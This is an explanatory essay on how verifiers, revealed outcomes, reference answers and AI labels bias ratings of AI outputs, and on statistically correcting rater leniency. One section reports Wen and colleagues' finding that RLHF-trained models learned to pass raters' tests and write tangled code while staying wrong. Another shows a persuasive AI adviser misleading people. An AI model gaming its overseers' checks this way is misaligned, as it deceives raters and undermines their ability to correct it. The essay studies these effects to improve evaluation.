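A developer's access to the verifier also matters. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. According to a conflict of interest statement that Epoch later added to Besiroglu and colleagues' announcement, Epoch withholds 50 randomly chosen solutions from OpenAI for separate testing. If a model did much better on problems whose solutions its developer had than on the withheld ones, that would suggest the access had helped.

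### Does it make more mistakes for some groups?

A verifier can be accurate overall and still make a fair rater look biased. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example from American health care, where health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted their health care costs. Cost was a biased measure of need because Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

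Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual illnesses. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that they had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among patients with very high risk scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

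Checking the algorithm's predictions against costs would not have revealed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that models could predict costs equally well for both groups. The bias came from using cost as the outcome, and it appeared only when the researchers used a second measure of health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the algorithm's maker confirmed the finding in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The maker and the researchers then greatly reduced the bias by predicting a combination of cost and health.

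A researcher studying human raters could easily make the same mistake. Suppose nurses rate patients' needs and the researcher checks the ratings against later costs. A nurse who gives equally sick Black and white patients the same rating would appear to overestimate the needs of Black patients. Training her to match the costs would teach her to underestimate those needs.

Physical measurements can have this problem too, because an instrument's errors can favour one group even when no human opinion affects the reading. The review *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood more accurately for some racial groups than for others because of differences in skin.

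Answer keys may penalise a dialect in a similar way. Imagine a key that compares an answer's wording with a model answer. It never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 5% of correct answers in standard English and 20% of correct answers in African American English. A perfect rater judges 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in each dialect:

| | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
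| Correct answers that the key accepts | 95 | 80 |
| Correct answers that the key rejects | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that the key rejects | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect rater's apparent accuracy | 97.5% | 90% |
| Perfect rater's apparent false acceptance rate | 4.8% | 16.7% |

The rater treats both dialects equally, but measured against the key she appears more than three times as lenient towards African American English. A second rater who rejects the same 25 correct answers as the key rejects correct answers in African American English four times as often as those in standard English, yet he would appear perfectly accurate and fair.

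Unequal verifier errors can also create a false difference between groups of raters if the groups judge different material. Suppose older raters judge mostly travel advice, where the key is wrong 15% of the time, and younger raters judge mostly mathematics, where it is wrong 2% of the time. Even if every rater is perfect, the older group will appear about 85% accurate and the younger group about 98%. Giving both groups the same outputs removes this difference, although a group that makes more of the same mistakes as the key will still look better than it is.

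An audit that reports only an overall error rate can easily miss the problem. If a tenth of the correct answers are in African American English, the key in the example rejects 6.5% of correct answers overall, which seems close to the 5% it rejects in standard English. A random sample of 200 correct answers would include only about 20 in African American English, of which the key would reject about 4. The designer should therefore sample each group separately, with enough outputs in each to compare the error rates.

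## Letting raters see results or check the work themselves

A designer with a reliable verifier can show raters its result before they rate, or let them check the work themselves, for example with a button that runs the code. Either should help raters who would otherwise have to judge an output by how convincing it looks. Few experiments have tested this on AI outputs, and the most ambitious took each participant about a hundred hours.

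### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of 43 research ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24.

Each of 43 researchers chose topics they knew and received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the work, then submitted code and a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores from before the experiments come from the team's previous study, in which experts rated only the written proposals.

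| Score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Change | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas started ahead on every measure and finished behind, but with only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish whether the human ideas were better. Si and colleagues also analysed the 181 reviews as if they were independent, which put the human ideas significantly ahead on everything except novelty. That analysis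 overstates the certainty, because the four or five reviews of each project all reflect the same strengths and weaknesses.

Even within each group, early and later scores were mostly weakly correlated. For AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so the proposals experts found most exciting tended to lead to less exciting projects.

The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. People who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that their score depended on it. People who read the finished project could see whether it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing requirements, which readers of the proposals had mostly overlooked.

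If the later effectiveness scores are closer to the truth, experts who read only the proposals overrated the AI ideas by about 1.8 points relative to the human ones. Neither panel knew who had written what, so something in the proposals themselves must have impressed the experts. It may have been ambition, since AI proposals often promised large studies with human participants. In six projects, the researchers replaced such a study with an automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions, so this explains only a small part of the drop in the AI ideas' scores.

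The design has two weaknesses as a test of how seeing the outcome affects raters. The first is that only some of the raters served on both panels. A stricter second panel would have lowered the scores of both human and AI ideas, so strictness alone can't explain why AI ideas fell further, but a difference in the panels' tastes could.

The other weakness is that the second panel received a full paper and code along with the results. No reviewers saw the finished paper without its results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning the outcome from the effect of having more to read. For example, the AI ideas lost a full point for novelty, even though a failed experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Reviewers may have recognised a familiar method once they saw the details, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else. Randomly assigning some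 reviewers to read the paper without its results would help distinguish between these explanations.

The later scores are also still human ratings, because reviewers saw the measured results but decided for themselves how much those results mattered. The experiment is good evidence that experts change their minds after seeing how an idea turned out, but weaker evidence that their final ratings are unbiased.

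*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a smaller comparison that points the same way. It used 26 pairs of research ideas, each made up of a version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this. The result shows that a text-only judgment often favours a different version from the one that researchers arrived at by experiment. Ten out of 26 is not an error rate, however, because some of the rewrites might have worked better.

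### Running the code

Raters can see results much sooner in programming. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public platform that works like Arena, except that visitors ask for programs and the platform runs both models' code. Visitors can try the programs, for example by playing a game or clicking through a website, and edit the code before they vote. The platform shows the two programs only when both are ready, so that a faster model doesn't gain votes for its speed. Over five months, it recorded more than 14,000 conversations with ten models.

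Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to run code to judge it reliably, but their study never compares people who ran the code with people who only read it. All 4,731 votes used in the ranking come from conversations in which the code had run. The claim is still plausible, since two programs can look equally competent when read even if only one of them works.

The improvement that Zhuo and colleagues report is in AI judges. They asked 15 models to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with its output as well, including error messages and screenshots. Thirteen models did better with the output. GPT-4o, for example, matched 54.6% of votes without it and 63.8% with it. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, where a screenshot shows a lot, and smaller for logic problems. The other two models did worse with the output, one of them falling from 57.3% to 46.8%.

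These percentages measure AI judges' agreement with voters who had seen the programs run. The judges agreed more with the voters once the judges saw roughly what the voters had seen. The study had no independent record of which programs were correct, so it can't show whether judges or voters became better at finding faults.

Of the 5,557 recorded sessions in which visitors used a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice a blank page or a game that doesn't respond to the keyboard, but probably too short to discover that a tax calculator gives wrong results for people with two jobs. Two experienced programmers later ran the programs from 470 of the comparisons and agreed with 80% and 86% of the original votes. This suggests that careless voting was not a major problem, but the programmers were also stating a preference and could have missed the same hidden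 faults.

An earlier experiment, *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), varied how easily people could check code. Seventeen people wrote Python with an AI assistant, some of them in an editor that continuously displayed the values the program was computing. The study compared whether each person believed the task had succeeded with whether the final code was correct. The display made people less likely both to accept broken code and to doubt working code, apparently because it made checking easier, though the benefit depended on the task. Seventeen people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and AI assistants now write programs far too long for anyone to follow value by value.

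### When a model learns to pass the raters' checks

Letting raters run code helps only if their checks catch the faults the model produces. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards a model for outputs people are likely to approve.

For the programming part, Wen and colleagues hired ten students who knew Python well. Each had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. In a pilot study, such raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues trained the model to pass the two easiest tests for each problem, as a cheap substitute for human approval. The verdicts from these tests correlated with those of the human raters (0.59) almost as closely as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

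The other part used questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version of the model on earlier human judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The table gives the raters' false acceptance rates for questions or problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

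| Task | Training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often, by 14.3 percentage points on programming. The raters did not know which version they were judging, and they worked slightly harder on the programs written after training, spending 558 seconds on each instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests.

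Before training, a faulty program typically failed the first test a rater tried, but after training, faulty programs could pass every test the rater wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. After one program passed four of a rater's tests, the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, which made faults harder to find by reading and left raters more dependent on the tests.

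Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a better reward, given only when the model chose the right answer or passed the full set of tests. The model's accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than before. Raters judging the programs also became more confident when they were right. Verified outcomes can therefore help raters who never see them, because a model trained on correctness is less likely to learn what raters overlook. The two easy tests were also a verifier, but a weak one that the model learned to exploit.

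The size of these effects may not carry over to current systems, because the models were small ones from 2023. Raters with more time would also probably have caught more errors. The reading result is in some doubt because the training details list only the question and answer options as the model's input, although the paper describes some arguments as quoting the passage selectively. If the model often lacked the passage, it had little chance of finding the right answer and could increase its reward mainly by arguing more persuasively. The programming result doesn't have this problem, because the model received the full description of each task.

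### Showing evidence or a verdict

Raters can't check a fact by running a test, but an AI assistant can search the web for them. It can show them only what it found, or add its judgment of whether the claim is true. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten versions of this help.

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Especially careful human raters labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, so the reference labels were themselves human judgments. An AI system that searched the web agreed with these labels for 87.7% of the sentences. Ordinary online workers without assistance agreed with them for 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

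Human raters were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers ran the system 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the same answer. For the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority human rating was right 71.3% of the time. Using human ratings for those sentences and AI ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

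Jain and colleagues then gave raters of the difficult sentences different amounts of help. Raters who saw the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict relied on the AI too much. When raters saw only search results and quoted evidence, their ratings improved where the AI was right and did not get worse where it was wrong. With this evidence, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. If the AI's ratings of the other sentences stayed the same, raters must have been right about roughly 85% of the 280 difficult ones.

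If designers had shown raters the AI's verdict as a known result, raters who followed it would have done worse than raters with no help, because the verdict was wrong on about 40% of these sentences. Raters who see evidence instead can reach their own conclusion and discard a source that doesn't support the claim.

But the evidence stopped helping raters as they gained experience, and the versions that pushed them towards a conclusion became harmful. A company that tests a checking tool on new raters should test it again after a few weeks.

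The potential gain may also be smaller in other kinds of work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the approach on a wider range of material. Simply combining human and AI judgments was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using AI alone. Humans were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their judgments could have added at most 8.9 points.

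### Raters who start with opposite beliefs

None of these experiments tested whether checking brings different kinds of raters closer to agreement. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks.

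Participants first judged a claim alone. In some sessions they then questioned two copies of GPT-4o, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. In others they questioned a single copy, which argued for a side chosen at random. In both, the AI had relevant sources to cite. Afterwards participants judged the claim again.

| Share of correct judgments | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
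|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both people with mainstream views and sceptics, so the gap between the two groups stayed at about 2 points. The paper emphasises a larger benefit for people with mainstream views, 15.2 points against 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare accuracy after a debate with accuracy after a single adviser. The mainstream figure is larger mainly because the single adviser made that group less accurate.

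The groups were so close in accuracy at the start that debate could only narrow the gap slightly. Groups can also be equally accurate but have opposite biases, for example if sceptics accept false claims that masks are useless while others accept false claims that masks are perfect.

The sessions with a single adviser also show how easily a persuasive AI can mislead people who can't check its claims. In 140 sessions, the participant began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and only 49.3% of these judgments were still correct afterwards. When the participant was wrong and the adviser right, 74.7% of the judgments became correct. Unlike the models that Wen and colleagues trained, the adviser was told to argue its side, but the result suggests that newer models can still easily mislead raters.

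Testing debate on raters with different prior beliefs does not show whether verified outcomes reduce differences between demographic groups. That is still unknown, because no published experiment appears to have randomly given some raters access to verified outcomes and reported the effect by age, sex or race.

Whether verifiable outcomes reduce bias may depend on how raters get them. Suppose experienced programmers reject 80% of broken programs and beginners reject 60%. Telling raters that a program failed its tests might bring both groups to 95%, because anyone can understand that. Giving them an empty window to write their own tests might bring the experienced group to 90% but the beginners to only 62%, widening the gap from 20 points to 28. If one demographic group includes more experienced programmers, the window would also widen the gap between demographic groups.

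### Paying raters for correct answers

Raters may also become more careful if they expect someone to check their answers later. This is practical because the designer can score them on items with known answers without revealing those answers while they work.

The best-known evidence comes from political surveys. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid some Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions whose answers made one party look good. Some could also earn money by saying they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, found that both payments and on-screen appeals for accuracy reduced partisan differences in answers about the economy.

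Paying people during a survey can't teach them the unemployment rate, so the gaps must have shrunk because some people had been giving the answer that suited their party when they knew, or could have worked out, a better one. Payment should reduce bias in AI ratings for the same reason if raters are expressing support for a favourite company or a dislike of AI. It should do much less when raters can't recognise the error, which may be why the bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment had no meaningful effect.

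Wen and colleagues also paid for accuracy, giving programming raters 9 dollars for a correct decision made with full confidence and 1 dollar for a wrong one. False acceptance still rose by 18 points after the model's training. Because every rater had the same incentive, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it, but the payment did not stop them from accepting faulty programs that passed their tests.

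If one group of raters accepts wrong outputs more often than another, a company can investigate why by offering a random half of each group a bonus for accuracy on gold items. If the gap shrinks among those offered the bonus, some raters could have answered more accurately all along. If it stays the same, the bonus may have been too small, or the raters may need training or a better way to check the work.

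## When to reveal the result so that it does not create new bias

Seeing a result can help raters notice faults, but it can also lead them to mark down sound work that turned out badly by chance. They may also judge an AI more harshly than a person for a similar mistake, reject correct answers that differ from the official answer, or accept an automatic verdict that is wrong. Designers can limit most of these problems by collecting one rating before they reveal the result and another afterwards.

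### Good decisions with bad endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to judge decisions that differed only in outcome. In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), 20 students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

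Baron and Hershey also used gambles with known odds, because a reader told that a patient died might suspect the doctor had missed a warning sign. In one gamble, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. Students rated the thinking behind his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they rated it 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated it 9.3 if the gamble would have won and 15.1 if it would have lost.

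Telling raters to ignore the result is unlikely to prevent the bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the medical experiment whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but they had still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four showed the bias.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. This gap was larger than in the original experiment, perhaps because many of the original students had remembered their answer to the matching case and repeated it. Only 44 people said that the outcome should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 versus 0.96). Everyone answered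 that question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their rating. Still, a designer who wants raters to disregard luck can't assume that they already share that aim.

Experts show the bias too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each real case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

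Part of this change may be reasonable. A reviewer could infer from a permanent injury that a lapse lasted longer than the summary suggested, and Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence when the judge knows less than the decision maker did. That explanation does not apply to the gamble, because the students knew the exact odds.

This matters more for AI outputs when luck plays a larger role in the result. A program that fails a fair test has a fault, so raters should mark it down, but a forecast or a treatment plan can fail even when it has no fault.

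### Mistakes by people and by machines

The same result may also affect a rating differently if the rater knows that a machine produced the output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people predict real outcomes, such as how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some participants saw how accurate a statistical model's earlier forecasts had been, some saw how accurate a person's had been, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus.

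The largest study, with 1,036 people, compared the model with the participants themselves. The model missed by about four ranks on average and the participants by about eight. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. They also had less confidence in the model (3.34 out of 5, versus 3.75 among people who had seen no results). People who had seen only their own, larger errors had almost as much confidence in themselves as people who had seen no results (2.78 versus 2.92), and that difference could be due to chance.

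It may have been sensible for people to lose some confidence in the model, because they could have expected too much of it, but not to abandon it for a worse forecaster. In another of the studies, which used forecasts of business students' success, the model's predictions would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its results, although in one study the difference could have been due to chance.

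*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people relied more on advice from algorithms than on advice from people. This is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding, since their participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human forecaster until they saw the model's errors. Control may also matter. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

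Neither of these later papers was designed to test whether long experience weakens or reverses the reaction to errors. Someone who has used chatbots for years may be less bothered by another mistake, or may expect mistakes and see more of them. These experiments also measured bets on future forecasts, not scores for finished work, so applying their results to ratings is an inference.

A designer can test whether revealing the result creates new bias by randomly varying whether raters see it and whether the output is labeled as written by a person or an AI. Suppose seeing a failed test result lowers raters' scores for a program by 2 points when they think a person wrote it and by 3 when they think an AI did. The extra point is an effect of the label that appears only when raters see the result, and hiding the source should prevent it.

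### Correct answers that differ from the reference

In many rating tasks, raters see the result as a reference answer, such as a model solution or a professional translation. This works well for arithmetic but less well for tasks with many correct answers.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, gave 20 English speakers the same 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences. Each of four groups of five raters compared them with a different professional translation. They rated how much of the professional translation's meaning the machine translation conveyed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The groups' average ratings ranged from 1.98 to 2.74.

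One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you". Its score depended on the reference:

| Reference that the raters saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 |
| However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 |
| However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 |
| But you can't choose that. | 2.8 |

Raters who gave the low scores may have been careful. The instructions asked about the reference's meaning, and "Not everything is up to you" is a weaker claim than "all this is beyond your control". The mistake was treating one reference as a full substitute for the Chinese sentence.

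The experiment probably overstates the usual size of the problem because Fomicheva and Specia chose sentences for which the machine translation resembled some references much more than others. Each group also had only five raters, so a few strict people could account for some of the difference in averages. Raters with the same reference agreed with each other only slightly more (0.37, where 1 is perfect) than raters with different ones (0.33). The finding is also contested, and Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) re-examined the question in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*.

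Fomicheva and Specia recommend comparing a translation with the original text. For other AI outputs, raters can similarly judge the answer against the question before seeing the reference. The form can then have raters name something the answer gets wrong before they take off any points. Using a different method from the model solution is not in itself an error.

### Agreeing with an automatic verdict

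A revealed result may also be another judge's opinion. At the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which compares search systems on shared tasks, judges rated whether each sentence in an AI answer had full, partial or no support from the passage it cited. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,742 human judgments made from scratch with 4,165 made after the judge had seen a label from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time from scratch and 72% of the time after seeing its label.

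The two sets covered different topics, so the label may not explain the whole increase. GPT-4o gave fewer "partial support" labels in the second set, and people often disagreed with those, so this may have contributed. But if people had agreed with each kind of label as often as they did when labeling from scratch, the second set's mix of labels would have raised overall agreement only to about 57%. The second set of topics could still have been easier in other ways.

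The increase was largest where the decision was hardest:

| GPT-4o's label | Human judge agreed, from scratch | Human judge agreed, after seeing the label |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 84% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| Full support | 66% | 76% |

GPT-4o's label was full support and the human's was no support in about the same share of judgments in both sets (5.9% and 6.3%). This suggests that judges still rejected labels that seemed plainly wrong but often accepted GPT-4o's label in borderline cases.

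The higher agreement doesn't show that the judgments improved. Imagine a rater who is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's. After seeing the AI's answers, she switches to them in a random half of the cases where the two disagree:

| | AI is right 70% of the time | AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before she sees the AI's answers | 62% | 74% |
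| Agreement afterwards | 81% | 87% |
| Her accuracy before | 80% | 80% |
| Her accuracy afterwards | 75% | 85% |

Agreement rises in both columns, but her accuracy falls if the AI is less accurate than she is. When she switches at random, the change in her accuracy is the share of disagreements in which she switches, multiplied by the AI's accuracy minus her own. She can do better if she can tell when the AI is right.

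The TREC study offers some evidence that GPT-4o was often the better judge. Another person rejudged 537 of the disagreements. For those from the first set, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31% of the time, and chose a third answer in the rest. However, nobody rechecked the cases where the human and GPT-4o had agreed, which would include any mistakes the judges had adopted from GPT-4o. Checking a random sample of those cases would show whether the label had made the judges more accurate.

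Agreement on individual sentences may not matter much if the goal is to rank AI systems. Even when human judges worked from scratch, their judgments and GPT-4o's ranked the competing systems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on one of the two main measures. The correlation was 0.79 in the set where judges saw the labels, perhaps because that set covered fewer topics.

### A rating before the result and another after it

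The following procedure addresses all four problems:

1. Hide the source, including any mention of it in the output.
2. Ask the rater to score the work and estimate how likely it is to be correct or succeed. Lock these answers.
3. Reveal the result and the evidence for it.
4. Ask for a second score and a reason for any change.
5. Record the quality of the process and the result as separate scores.

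The first score provides a baseline that the outcome experiments lacked. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues asked anyone to rate the heart surgery decision without knowing the outcome, so they can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. The first score also shows how accurate raters are without help, which a designer can't work out from judgments made after seeing an AI's label.

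In step 3, raters should see which test failed and with what input, not just the word "failed", so that they can notice if the test was unfair. An automatic verdict needs its own label, with its measured error rate, so that nobody mistakes it for a verified outcome.

Specific questions make it easier to judge the process separately from the outcome. The Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* advises hospitals to ask reviewers specific questions about the care in each case instead of its outcome. A code reviewer might similarly be asked whether the program handles an empty file. The hospital guidance is practical advice, not experimental evidence, but Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias.

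If possible, raters should finish all their first ratings before they see any results. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in a forecasting model after seeing 10 or 15 of its forecasts. Raters who learn that several AI answers were wrong may likewise become suspicious of the next one. That suspicion may be justified, but their later "first" ratings no longer measure unaided judgment.

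One weakness of this procedure is that raters may stick to their first score to seem consistent, much as Baron and Hershey's students repeated earlier answers. To measure this effect, a designer can show the result to a randomly chosen group from the start and compare their scores with the other raters' second scores. Raters should also score a few outputs twice without seeing the result, since people sometimes change their minds just from rereading.

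Rating everything twice is expensive. A company can use the full procedure on a random sample and collect single ratings for the rest.

### When to reveal the result at once

If raters are judging only correctness, there is little reason to delay showing them the result. A rater checking a sum should see the correct total immediately, and one checking whether a program works should see the test results. Making a first guess takes extra time, and the rater isn't separately judging the process, so there is no such judgment for outcome bias to distort. If the verifier is reliable enough, the company may not need a rater at all. Otherwise, the rater's job is to look for the verifier's mistakes, which requires seeing the result.

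The exception is a study of the raters themselves, because a gold item can't measure whether they recognise a wrong answer if they can already see the answer key.

### A sound forecast that fails

Suppose an AI system gives an 80% chance that a new tram line will open by 30 June. It explains that test runs have begun and that 16 of 20 comparable lines opened on time after reaching this stage. A flood then damages the depot, and the line opens in August. The procedure might produce this record:

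| Step | What the rater sees | What goes into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the source | The forecast and its reasons | The source, in a file closed to the rater |
| First rating | The same | Reasoning: 8 out of 10. Rater's own estimate: 75% |
| Reveal the result | The line did not open by 30 June because of a flood | Outcome: did not happen |
| Second rating | The forecast, its reasons and the result | Reasoning: 6 out of 10. Reason for change: "too confident" |
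| Separate scores | Nothing new | Reasoning: 8, then 6, with no specific fault named. Forecast error: 0.64 |

The last figure is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Here it is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. If the line had opened on time, the score would have been 0.04. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way, which is better than the 80% forecast scored here. But if the true chance is 80%, the 80% forecast is better on average, with a score of 0.16.

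The comment "too confident" doesn't identify a fault, because the forecast already allowed a 20% chance of delay. The designer should use the rater's first score, 8, for the reasoning. A lower score would be fair if the rater had pointed out that the line still lacked a safety certificate and that this was public when the AI made its forecast. Raters should look for such faults just as carefully when a forecast comes true.

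The failure is some evidence against the forecast. Suppose the rater was 90% sure that the true chance of the line opening on time was 80%, as forecast, and thought there was a 10% chance that it was only 40%. After the line fails to open on time, she should still be 75% sure that the forecast was right.

A designer with many forecasts can measure how much the results affect the ratings. Suppose 100 forecasts of 80% all received a first score of 8 for reasoning. If the second scores average 8.3 for those that came true and 6.2 for those that failed, the gap of 2.1 points is probably mostly outcome bias, though some failures may have exposed real faults. The designer should also count how many came true. If only 60 did, the forecasts were overconfident as a group, and the ones that came true deserve lower scores too.

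## Using a checked sample to correct the other ratings

A company with 10,000 rated outputs may be able to verify only a few hundred of them. If it chooses those at random, it can use them to measure how lenient each group of raters is and to correct what the other ratings imply:

1. Draw a random sample of the rated outputs and verify each one.
2. Calculate each group's true and false acceptance rates on the sample.
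3. Use those rates to correct the group's approval rate on the unchecked outputs.
4. Report a margin of error that allows for chance in both the ratings and the sample.

Most recent work on such corrections concerns language models that act as raters, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

### From approvals to good outputs

The standard correction for approve-or-reject ratings comes from medicine. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, and explained how to correct it. Raters are like medical tests in that some of their approvals and some of their rejections are wrong.

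Let s be the true share of good outputs, t the rater's true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. Approvals consist of good outputs that the rater rightly approves and bad ones that the rater wrongly approves:

observed approval = s × t + (1 − s) × f = f + s × (t − f).

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by t − f gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

s = (observed approval − f) ÷ (t − f).

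In the earlier example, group A approved 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, while group B approved 80% and 20%. Suppose each group now rates a separate set of 1,000 new outputs. In each set, 600 are correct, though nobody knows this yet.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs approved | 540 of 600 | 480 of 600 |
| Bad outputs approved | 120 of 400 | 80 of 400 |
| Observed approval | 66% | 56% |
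| Correction | (66 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) | (56 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) |
| Estimated share of good outputs | 60% | 60% |

The 10-point gap disappears because it came entirely from A's leniency. If both groups had rated the same outputs, the company would already know that the true share was the same for both. The correction is more useful when groups judge different material, as they often do.

Uncorrected approval rates can be too low as well as too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI judge with the same error rates as group A. The judge's approval rate is higher than the true share of good outputs when that share is below 75%, and lower when it is above 75%. If an AI system improved from 60% good outputs to 90%, group A's approval rate would rise only from 66% to 84%, so a 30-point improvement would look like 18 points.

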